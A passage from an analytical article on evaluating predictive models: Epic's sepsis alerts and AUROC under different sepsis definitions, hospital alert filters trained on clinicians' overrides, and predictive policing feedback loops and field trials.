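| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
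| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The warning times cover only the cases the model caught. When the researchers excluded scores from after the first order, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site, much less than the first model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Most alerts were still false. At Michigan, staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

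Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the evaluation excluded sepsis cases that met the criteria within that hour without one. These cases are hard to predict, and they made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues trained the second version on data from Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in and around Massachusetts, and ran it there for 198,494 visits in 2024. Clinicians couldn't see the scores, so the model didn't influence their orders. The researchers compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis. The positive predictive values are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

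| Definition | Main use | What sets the time of onset | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and building models | The first culture or antibiotics | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's quality measure | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | A culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

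Sepsis-3 produced more than twice as many cases as SEP-1. A vendor could truthfully report an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94 for the same model and patients, depending on how sepsis is defined, so the figure means little without the definition. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC, but Sepsis-3 gives the highest positive predictive value. This is partly because Sepsis-3 counts more patients as having sepsis, which makes any given flag more likely to be right.

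The SEP-1 result is mildly reassuring about leakage. The model learned from Sepsis-3 labels but did well on SEP-1, which defines onset by the patient's condition and not by the time of an order.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test, counting only scores from before the first blood culture or first intravenous antibiotics. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall, but their version of Sepsis-3 already set the onset at the first culture or antibiotics, so the extra cut-off removed few scores. Lactate tests play no part in setting that onset, which makes the first lactate order a more independent cut-off. When the researchers counted only scores from before that order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

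That fall may overstate the model's reliance on orders. In the same test, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This measure tends to be higher when more of the patients have the condition, so the test may have left out many healthier patients whose lactate was never measured. The remaining patients would be more alike and harder to rank. Even so, 0.75 is far better than chance, so the second version seems to give some warning before doctors show signs of suspecting sepsis.

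### What the improvement can and cannot be credited to

Epic changed the target, the type of model, the inputs and the training data together. Nobody outside the company has tested these changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of any improvement came from the new target.

The patients differed between studies too. Kamran's team studied patients admitted to hospital, whereas the newer studies included everyone who came to the emergency department. Most of them go home the same day and are easy to rank as low risk. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 for all emergency department visits but only 0.75 for patients who were admitted. Comparing 0.47 in one study with 0.90 in another therefore exaggerates the improvement.

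Wong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running both versions on the same patients. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four sites, and the second version did better at every site. The second version is therefore an improvement, but the first performed much better on these patients, under this definition of sepsis, than its reputation suggests.

Local tuning probably isn't the whole explanation. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86, within the range Wong's team found for tuned models.

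But the result was much worse when Tuttle and colleagues judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed in the next eight hours, with an AUROC of 0.62 and a positive predictive value of 4%. One reason is that using the highest score treats the two groups of patients differently. For a patient with sepsis, the highest score is taken only from the eight hours before onset, so any earlier false alarms are ignored. For everyone else, it is taken from the whole stay, but those stays were short, with a median of 4.7 hours, so there were few chances for a false alarm. In Kamran's study, the patients without sepsis stayed much longer, so the same method could have had the opposite effect.

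Dutta's team also looked eight hours ahead from each score and got an AUROC of 0.84 with a tuned model. Tuning may explain part of the difference between 0.62 and 0.84. However, Tuttle's team calculated the AUROC separately for each hour since admission and averaged the results, so a model can't raise its AUROC just by giving higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common.

The new label also depends on clinicians. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection, which Wong's team identified by a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If nobody treats Ms. I for sepsis, she counts as a patient without it, and an alert about her counts as a false alarm. The good results before the first order show that the model can often predict, some hours ahead, which patients doctors will treat for sepsis, and that could save time. They don't show that it finds patients whom doctors would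 otherwise miss altogether.

At Wong's four sites, the alerts could also have influenced the labels, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make the patient a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the sites had already been using alerts from the first version and their sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch. Dutta's results support this view, since the model performed similarly in that study with its scores hidden.

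A hospital could get a more accurate picture of which patients had sepsis by asking doctors to review the full charts of a random sample, including some patients who never had a culture or antibiotics. Like random tax audits, these reviews could find cases that would otherwise be missed. They could still miss some, because a chart contains little about an illness that nobody investigated.

### Whether patients did better

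An alert can help patients even if its model predicts poorly, so evidence on outcomes is separate from the AUROC. Most of that evidence comes from comparing periods before and after a hospital introduced alerts.

One such study of Epic's model, by Cull and colleagues in 2023, found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began. Dutta and colleagues consider this result highly vulnerable to bias. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital paying more attention to sepsis may diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if nobody's care improves.

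*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) avoids that problem by counting deaths among all inpatients. It compares 86,884 stays from before clinicians in one health system could see the scores with 14,254 stays from the four months afterwards. Models trained on the earlier period were used to estimate what would have happened without the alerts. Mortality was 1.21%, compared with an expected 1.82%. Patients received antibiotics in 43.5% of stays, compared with an expected 47.0%, which is encouraging because false alarms could easily lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

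However, the fall in mortality, a third of all expected deaths, looks too large for the alerts alone to have caused. If sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths, as it does nationally, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths. Other changes between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the time of year, probably account for much of the difference.

Studies of other companies' and universities' models report smaller effects. HealthDay's *AI Model for Early Prediction of Sepsis Improves Outcomes* describes a before-and-after study of COMPOSER, a model from the University of California San Diego, in which mortality among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points. A study of another system, TREWS, included 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, adjusted mortality was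 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But clinicians weren't assigned to respond quickly or slowly, so the patients they responded to faster may have differed in other ways.

The only randomised evidence here concerns the first Epic model, which did so badly in Michigan. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised study in the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland. MetroHealth reports that patients whose clinicians could see the warnings received antibiotics sooner and had more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the model, which found no improvement in time to antibiotics.

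The MetroHealth and Michigan results are compatible. MetroHealth's alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so they could have sped up antibiotics even for patients like Mr. H, whose doctor already suspected sepsis before the alert.

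## Filtering out alerts that clinicians ignore

Sepsis warnings are a small part of what hospital software shows its users. Most alerts come from simple rules, such as one that warns a doctor who prescribes a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. Clinicians often override these alerts, meaning they close them and carry on. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts and found average override rates between 46% and 96%.

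When most alerts are irrelevant, alert fatigue makes clinicians less responsive even to the important ones. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) surveyed doctors and dentists at Gunma University Hospital in Japan. Of the 150 respondents who prescribed drugs, 81% said they got too many alerts, 68% felt they might miss an important one and 55% sometimes dismissed alerts without reading them. Only a quarter of those invited responded, and people annoyed by alerts may have been more likely to respond.

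Hospitals already record how users respond to each alert. A model trained on those records can predict which alerts staff are likely to accept, and the hospital can hide the rest. Because the training label is acceptance, the model predicts what the clinician will do, not whether the patient is in danger. In the invented example, such a filter would hide the Type B flags first, although most of them were correct.

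### What an override shows

Many overrides reflect sound judgement. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) examined the comments that clinicians left when they declined alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Reasons for declining a flu vaccine alert included "patient declined" and "out of season". Clinicians who declined an alert about naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, sometimes said that they had already prescribed it or would deal with it later. A label based on clicks records all these responses as rejections.

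Even clinicians who override many alerts are often right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by the 62 primary care clinicians with the highest override rates. Reviewers considered 68% of the overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

The override rate alone doesn't show how many overrides were mistakes. In one outpatient study covered by Poly and colleagues, clinicians overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. So for every 100 alerts of each kind, clinicians wrongly overrode about 6 allergy alerts and 69 kidney alerts. A hospital that used override rates to choose which alerts to hide would treat the two kinds almost identically.

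Inappropriately overriding an alert can put patients at risk. In an intensive care study from the same review, there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

Alert fatigue makes the label less reliable because tired clinicians also reject good alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022) found that only 7.3% of the alerts in one hospital system were clinically appropriate. Doctors responded inappropriately to 6% of all alerts, and almost two-thirds of those responses were to appropriate alerts. This implies that doctors responded wrongly to about half of the appropriate alerts. A model trained on their clicks would learn to suppress many of those alerts.

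### False negatives that are only missed acceptances

*Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier model that could have hidden 294,871 medication alerts, 54.1% of those in its test data, with a reported false-negative rate of 0.9%.

A false negative here is an alert that the model would have hidden but a clinician had accepted, not a missed illness, as it usually is in medicine. There were 430 of these, out of roughly 48,000 accepted alerts. The other 294,441 alerts the model would have hidden counted as correctly hidden because clinicians had not accepted them. If 10% of those overrides had been mistakes, the model would have hidden more than 29,000 alerts that needed a response, and its false-negative rate would still have been 0.9%.

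Such a filter has a reasonable defence. Clinicians had already ignored those alerts, so hiding them would have changed little at the time, and fewer interruptions might have helped staff notice the remaining alerts. But a hospital that hides an important alert also loses the chance to find out why staff ignore it and to respond by rewriting the alert, sending it to someone else or training the staff.

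### Vanderbilt's 1,727 candidate rules

For their newer study, Liu and colleagues used 2,991,823 alerts that appeared at Vanderbilt in 2019 and 2020. They labelled an alert as accepted if the user took the suggested action, such as removing a drug order, and as not accepted if the user overrode it, cancelled it or did nothing. Users accepted 12.3% of the alerts. The best model used details of the patient, the user and the setting to predict users' responses, with an AUROC of 0.919.

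Despite its high AUROC, the model would have made a poor automatic filter at the threshold used in the evaluation. It correctly identified only 44% of accepted alerts, so if Vanderbilt had hidden every alert the model predicted users would reject, users would have missed the other 56%.

The researchers instead turned the patterns into rules that people could read and check, such as "do not show the breast cancer screening alert for hospice patients". Each candidate rule had to pass several statistical tests. One required users to have declined more than 98% of the alerts the rule would hide. Another allowed for small samples by estimating the probability that the true acceptance rate was very low. For example, if users had accepted 16 out of 1,000 alerts, there would be a 78% probability that the true rate was no higher than 2%.

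This process produced 1,727 candidate rules. The researchers counted 96 of them as helpful. Of those, 76 fully or partly matched changes Vanderbilt had already made, and clinicians considered the other 20 correct. The 96 rules would have removed 9.3% of the alerts.

One helpful rule turned off a pregnancy warning about certain painkillers for patients on the postpartum ward, because they had already given birth. Vanderbilt had made the same change in August 2020.

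Another candidate rule would have turned off an alert about suicidal thoughts for staff whose main department was a psychiatric consultation service. The alert asked them to assess the patient's safety immediately. Clinicians rejected the rule because the user's department didn't affect whether the patient needed the alert, and they suggested retraining the staff instead. Some staff may have had good reasons to decline the alert, such as being in the middle of an assessment, but no one could tell this from their clicks.

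Human reviewers also caught a rule that would have stopped nurses at a hospital for adults from seeing reminders to record children's weights. A reviewer thought the low acceptance rate might mean staff there needed more training. Hiding the reminder would have made the problem harder to notice.

The other 1,631 rules were not necessarily harmful. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of them reviewers thought would put patients at risk. They checked all 1,727 candidates against alerts from March to June 2023 and found that 702 covered situations that no longer triggered alerts, mostly because Vanderbilt had retired the alert.

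### How much the review can show

Vanderbilt held monthly meetings to review alerts with low acceptance rates, so the people who changed the alerts were partly using the same signal as the model. When the model proposes a change they had already made, that suggests it can reproduce their decisions, but not that the decisions were safe.

Human reviewers had missed 22% of the helpful changes the model found, and Vanderbilt made another 16% only after 2022. Reviewers can't easily consider hundreds of possible exceptions to every alert, especially in parts of the hospital where they don't work. The model can generate possible exceptions, and clinicians can then decide whether each one makes medical sense.

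Two alerts about routine tasks account for 92% of the alerts that the helpful rules would have removed. One prompts staff to confirm that a patient has arrived in bed, and the other reminds them to finish reviewing the medicines a patient takes at home. The pregnancy alert accounts for only 462 of the 278,807.

Reviewers may also have reasons other than patient benefit for keeping an alert. Vanderbilt's committee disagreed about whether to stop showing the naloxone alert when doctors renewed a prescription, and kept it for renewals because Tennessee law strongly encourages naloxone prescribing. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that clinicians elsewhere judged alerts by their acceptance rates, their effect on care and patients' outcomes, while administrators were more concerned with whether an alert worked as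 designed and helped the hospital follow regulations or respond to safety incidents.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes the proposed reduction as "maintaining patient safety". The researchers analysed past alerts but did not test whether the reduction was safe, and they wrote that its effect on patients' outcomes was unknown.

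### Hiding vaccine alerts in a working clinic

New York University's health system has tried filtering live alerts. Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, describe a model they built to predict whether a clinician would respond to a reminder about the shingles vaccine. For scheduled appointments, the system hid reminders that scored below a threshold, which it updated daily with the aim of hiding about half of them.

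The researchers turned the filter on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. When on, it hid 44% of the reminders that would have appeared. Clinicians ordered an average of 326 vaccines a week with the filter on and 331 with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is encouraging, but three weeks of each is too short to rule out a fall in orders of, say, 10%.

The clinician's past responses most influenced whether the filter hid a reminder. Suppose Mr. J and Ms. K are the same age and both need the vaccine. Mr. J's doctor usually responds to reminders and Ms. K's doctor rarely does, so the filter is more likely to hide the reminder about Ms. K. Hiding it at one visit may make little difference to her, since her doctor would probably have ignored it. But if the filter hides reminders at every visit, her doctor has fewer chances to start responding to them.

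Chen and colleagues could not measure how clinicians would have responded to the hidden reminders, the same selective labels problem found in ordinary tax audits. The filter did not apply to walk-in visits or a patient's first primary care appointment, so those visits still provided some new evidence. A hospital could also show a small random share of the alerts it would normally hide. It would need someone to review the patients' records to find out whether those alerts were right, not just whether staff accepted them.

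### MedGuard and the missing diagnosis

A high acceptance rate can also be hard to interpret. MedGuard, made by the Taiwanese company AESOP Technology, warns doctors when nothing in a patient's record seems to explain a prescribed drug. It might flag an immunosuppressant for someone whose only recorded conditions are diabetes and insomnia. The newer version also suggests diagnoses that would explain the drug, and the doctor can add one to the record.

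*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined how 44 doctors at a hospital in Taichung used MedGuard during 2023. At least one author is affiliated with AESOP. MedGuard flagged 10,006 of 438,558 prescriptions, and doctors accepted at least one suggestion for 56.55% of the flagged prescriptions.

According to the researchers, every accepted suggestion changed the prescription or added a missing diagnosis. They don't say how many did each, so the acceptance rate can't show how often MedGuard stopped a patient from getting the wrong drug. The diagnosis doctors accepted most often was high blood pressure. For amlodipine, a common blood pressure drug, all 92 accepted suggestions added that diagnosis. In such cases, the drug was probably right and the record incomplete.

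In an earlier study of a previous version, which didn't suggest diagnoses, doctors accepted 48.88% of alerts. Of the accepted alerts, 28.08% led to a changed prescription, or about 14 changed prescriptions for every 100 alerts. These figures can't be applied to the newer version, because the earlier study also counted an alert as accepted if the doctor merely acknowledged it.

Adding a correct diagnosis is still useful. MedGuard's stated goal includes more complete records, which can help other doctors and prevent false alerts later. But a doctor might add a wrong diagnosis to get rid of an alert. Rheumatologists often prescribe omeprazole to protect patients' stomachs from steroids, but MedGuard tended to suggest that these patients had acid reflux or an ulcer. The rheumatologists accepted none of its suggestions. Accepting them would have raised the acceptance rate and could have put illnesses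 in patients' records that they didn't have.

Acceptance fell from 72% to 51% during the year. The researchers suggest that doctors learned to avoid obvious problems, leaving harder cases for MedGuard to flag. If so, a falling acceptance rate could be a sign of success. But the number of doctors using the system also grew from 17 to 44, and new departments joined, so the change may partly reflect who was using it.

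### Evidence on harm to patients

Showing fewer alerts can improve care when a hospital chooses them by medical risk. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* describes a trial with 9,887 intensive care patients in which doctors saw alerts only for highly relevant drug interactions. The use of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12 to 14%, and patients spent less time in intensive care. The trial didn't test a filter trained on which alerts clinicians accept.

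An alert that clinicians dislike may still affect what they do. After its survey, the Gunma hospital removed two types of alert, which had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. One of them warned that the hospital would be paid less for a prescription with seven or more drugs, under a government policy to discourage overprescribing. Doctors had ranked this alert the second most problematic. After the hospital removed it, the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, a statistically significant increase. Takizawa and colleagues saw no resulting harm to patients, but they did not track patients' outcomes systematically.

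*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts, 58 of which reported no patient outcomes. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured harm to patients after a hospital hid alerts using a model trained on which alerts clinicians accepted. The safety of such filters therefore remains largely untested, although there is no direct evidence that they have harmed anyone.

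Hospitals can also reduce alerts without training a model to predict how clinicians will respond to them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that models trained on those responses may perpetuate poor clinical decisions, and proposes checking whether the patient has already taken the drug without a reaction. If a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy but he has since taken penicillin safely several times, the hospital has a medical reason to hide the warning, whether or not his doctor would have accepted it.

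## Predictive policing and records made by earlier patrols

Predictive policing software can learn from what officers found on past patrols, much as a hospital filter trained on clicks learns from how staff responded to past alerts. Officers find crimes only in the places they visit. If the software keeps sending them back to those places, its records may come to reflect where officers patrolled more than where crime occurred.

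Place-based systems forecast where and when crime is likely. The best known, PredPol, marked small boxes on a map for officers to visit during a shift. Its maker changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. Person-based systems score individuals by their risk of being involved in crime. Chicago's police used one to produce a ranking called the Strategic Subject List. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* describes a 22-year-old man with no record of violence who learned he was on the list when an officer came to his door to warn him.

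### Small boxes and the accuracy index

An officer can't use a forecast that burglary will rise across a district to choose which street to patrol. Joshi, D'Ath and colleagues (2020), in *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime*, note that a large hotspot may contain a lot of crime but is of little use if the police can't patrol it effectively. Maps therefore score higher on some measures when their flagged cells lie close together or change little over time. Joshi and colleagues warn against judging a map by its stability alone, because a good forecast should change when crime moves.

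The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of all crimes that happen inside the flagged area. A map that flags the whole city has a hit rate of 100%. The Predictive Accuracy Index (PAI) corrects for this by dividing the hit rate by the share of the city flagged:

PAI = (*n*/*N*)/(*a*/*A*),

where *n* of the *N* crimes fall in the flagged area *a*, and *A* is the total area. Boxes placed at random would score about 1 on average.

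Imagine a city of 100 square kilometres with 200 burglaries a month, and two possible maps.

| Map | Area flagged | Burglaries inside | Share of all burglaries | PAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 5 km² | 60 | 30% | 6 |
| Narrow | 1 km² | 20 | 10% | 10 |

The narrow map scores higher but covers a third as many burglaries. If the police can patrol only one square kilometre, they should use it. If they can patrol all five, choosing the narrow map for its higher PAI would leave 40 more burglaries outside the patrolled area. When two maps are the same size, the one that covers more crime scores higher, so the problem arises only when the designer can choose the size.

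### A contest with a minimum area

In 2017, the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, held a contest with up to $1.2 million in prizes. Contestants forecast where people in Portland, Oregon, would call for the police over periods from one week to three months. They could choose a cell size from 62,500 to 360,000 square feet for their maps, and had to flag a total of 0.25 to 0.75 square miles in a city of about 148 square miles.

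Half the prizes were for the highest PAI, which the rules called effectiveness. The other half were for efficiency, measured by the Prediction Efficiency Index (PEI). The PEI is the number of crimes a map covers divided by the largest number that any map flagging the same amount of area could have covered.

*Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts* (Mohler and Porter, 2017) describes an entry that won nine of the 20 PAI prizes for large businesses. Mohler and Porter fixed their cells at the smallest size allowed and trained their models to maximise the PAI directly. Judging by their scores, they also flagged roughly the smallest area allowed. One of their one-week forecasts covered 1 of 20 burglaries and scored 29.5. A forecast that flagged three times the area and covered 2 of the 20 would have scored 19.7.

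Another winning team aimed for the PEI instead. Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods*, report that their best settings spanned the full range of cell sizes and flagged areas. They note that the best cells for one index will often not be the best for the other.

Hunt (2018), in *NIJ’s Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge*, found a similar pattern across the 62 algorithms in the contest. Smaller cells and smaller flagged areas tended to raise the PAI but not the PEI. A police department that switched to smaller cells could therefore appear more effective without improving its strategy. Hunt suggests that the PAI may need a penalty for small cells, but defends the idea behind the index, since the area to patrol roughly represents the money and staff required.

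Mohler and Porter add that the two indices agree when the number of hotspots and the police resources are fixed. A force can therefore avoid most of the problem by first deciding how much ground it can patrol and then comparing maps. The contest's minimum area limited the problem, because without it an entrant could have flagged a single busy block and achieved a very high PAI.

### Which crimes enter the data

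Police records contain crimes that the public reported and crimes that officers discovered. Victims report most of the burglaries and car thefts that police know about, regardless of where officers patrol. Drug possession usually enters the records because an officer stopped or searched someone. More patrols can therefore produce more records of drug possession even if drug use stays the same.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model predictive policing with one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded incident, red for district A and black for district B. Every day, the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. The chance of visiting a district therefore equals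 its share of the recorded incidents.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the shares settle at a level that depends on the starting balls and early luck. The officer may go to district A 80% of the time indefinitely, and the records will seem to justify this split.

Now suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. Ensign and colleagues aim to divide patrols in proportion to crime, which would send 52.4% of them to district B. They prove that district B's share instead approaches 100%. Each visit there adds slightly more balls on average than a visit to district A, which leads to more visits and still more balls.

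With such similar crime rates, this takes a very long time. On average, the number of black balls grows in proportion to the number of red balls raised to the power 1.1. Starting from one ball of each colour, the urn would need to hold tens of billions of balls before district B received 90% of the patrols. Software that discards old records can reach that share much sooner. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every round. They used estimated rates for two Oakland neighbourhoods, 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and nearly all patrols went to the neighbourhood with the higher rate within about 1,000 simulated days.

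Reported incidents weaken the loop because they come from both districts every day. The table applies the paper's formula to the example with rates of 10% and 11%, assuming that residents' reports reflect the true crime rates.

| Weight on discovered incidents | Weight on reported incidents | Long-run share of patrols in district B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 53.6% |
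| 0% | 100% | 52.4% |

Even a 10% weight on reports keeps district B from receiving all the patrols, and with equal weights the distortion is about one percentage point. A system trained on burglary reports therefore has much less of this problem than one trained on drug arrests.

To correct for this, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the discovered incidents from places that get more patrols. Suppose the officer makes 900 visits to one district and 100 to another, and finds a crime on 10% of visits to each. The raw records then contain 90 incidents from the first district and 10 from the second. The software keeps each incident with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols, so it keeps 10% of the first district's incidents and 90% of the second's. That leaves nine from each, which correctly reflects their equal crime rates. Giving incidents less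 weight as patrols increase has the same effect without discarding data.

In their simulations, the correction brought patrols close to the true proportions, both in the urn and in a version of PredPol. It changes only the data going in, so a police force could use it without access to a vendor's code. But it needs a record of where officers went, and it assumes they discover crime at the true rate wherever they go. If officers search people more readily in one district, discarding records in proportion to patrols won't remove that bias. Occasional random patrols, like random tax audits, would at least keep some data coming from neglected districts.

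### Simulated drug patrols in Oakland

The Oakland figures came from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) summarises. They tested what PredPol's published algorithm would do if police used it to look for drug crime. They ran the algorithm on Oakland's 2010 police records of drug crime and compared the places it picked with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey.

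The survey suggested drug use was widespread across the city, but police records were concentrated in a few areas, mainly West Oakland and neighbourhoods around International Boulevard. The algorithm would have sent officers mostly to those areas, where many residents were Black or Latino. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, it recommended the same places even more often.

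This was a simulation, so no officer in Oakland followed these predictions, and The Markup (2021) notes that the study used none that PredPol had issued. Another objection is that people may buy or use drugs away from home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near a person's home. It adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on the survey being right, because the extra incidents discovered in targeted places would make even representative data unrepresentative.

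That reply is correct for crimes that officers discover, but whether it matters in practice depends on what data police forces put into the software. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, say that most place-based systems use data on crimes reported mainly by the public, such as burglary, robbery and assault. They accept that feedback is still possible, but it would then direct patrols towards places where people call the police.

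### Testing the forecasts in Los Angeles

The most detailed field evidence comes from Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015). *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* tested an algorithm that gives each map cell a background crime rate and raises the expected rate there for a while after every new crime, somewhat as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which are mostly reported by victims.

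The trial covered 510 test days in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. For each shift, the algorithm and a crime analyst each chose 20 boxes on the map, 150 metres on a side. Officers received one of the two maps at random and didn't know that there were two kinds. Their instructions were to "get in the box" whenever they had time.

The algorithm's forecasts were more accurate than the analysts'. Across the three divisions, 4.2% of the target crimes happened inside its boxes on the days officers used them, compared with 2.2% for the analysts' boxes. Its map was also easier to plan around. In one division, 97% of its boxes stayed in the same place from one day to the next, compared with 27% of the analysts'.

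Whether the better forecasts prevented more crime is less clear. Mohler and colleagues estimated how daily crime changed with the time officers spent in the boxes. On the algorithm's days, 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, this came to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4%. On the analysts' days, the reduction was 3.5%, which was not statistically significant.

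CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, describes the difference between the algorithm and the analysts as statistically significant. But Brantingham and Mohler, who both worked on the trial, later wrote with Valasik that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. The raw counts from the Foothill division fit this more cautious reading, with 346 target crimes on the algorithm's 62 days and 347 on the analysts' 62.

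Officers' workload may also explain the link between patrol time and crime. The maps were assigned at random, but the time officers spent in the boxes was not. Officers went there between calls, and they probably had less free time on days with more crime. Crime would then be lower on days with more patrolling even if the patrols deterred nobody. Several of the researchers also had a financial stake in PredPol, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*.

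### Who was arrested

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to examine arrests. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests per division were also about the same, with a slight fall in one division that could be due to chance.

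Inside the boxes, however, officers made about twice as many arrests on days when the algorithm chose the boxes. Those boxes also had more crime, so the researchers compared arrests with recorded crimes.

| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts' boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

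Only the difference in Foothill was statistically significant, and there the rate was lower in the algorithm's boxes.

These results are reassuring only about whether switching from an analyst's map to this algorithm's changed who was arrested. They can't show whether arrests under both maps were biased, and they leave out stops and searches that didn't end in arrest. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that police have discretion to pursue. For example, if the doubled arrests inside the boxes had gone back into the model as new crimes, the boxes would have appeared more dangerous partly because officers were there. The trial's algorithm avoided most of this problem by learning only from burglaries and vehicle crimes.

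### Shreveport, Chicago and Plainfield

Other evaluations of predictive policing have been less favourable. In Shreveport, Louisiana, the research organisation RAND ran a seven-month randomised trial in 2012. Three police districts used a model's forecasts of property crime and three used ordinary crime maps. The R Street Institute reports that property crime did not fall meaningfully in the districts with forecasts. With only six districts, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

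RAND also evaluated an early version of Chicago's person-based list, which named 426 people at high risk of gun violence. The researchers made a non-randomised comparison between people on the list and similar people who were not on it. They found that being listed made no clear difference to the chance of being shot or killed, but that listed people were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police may have used the names as leads when investigating shootings, which would have been much easier than finding a way to protect the people named. Chicago stopped using the list in 2019.

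The police department in Plainfield, New Jersey, paid $20,500 for its first year of Geolitica but, officials say, never used it to direct patrols. That made Plainfield a useful place to test the forecasts, because when officers visit a forecast area and no crime follows, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the visit prevented a crime. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares forecasts with crime reports for 297 days in 2018. It excludes 129 forecasts where records showed an officer in the area at the time, leaving 23,631 forecasts.

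A forecast counted as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in that place during that shift. By this test, 0.6% of the robbery and aggravated assault forecasts were correct, and 0.1% of the burglary forecasts were. The software predicted 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types it forecast.

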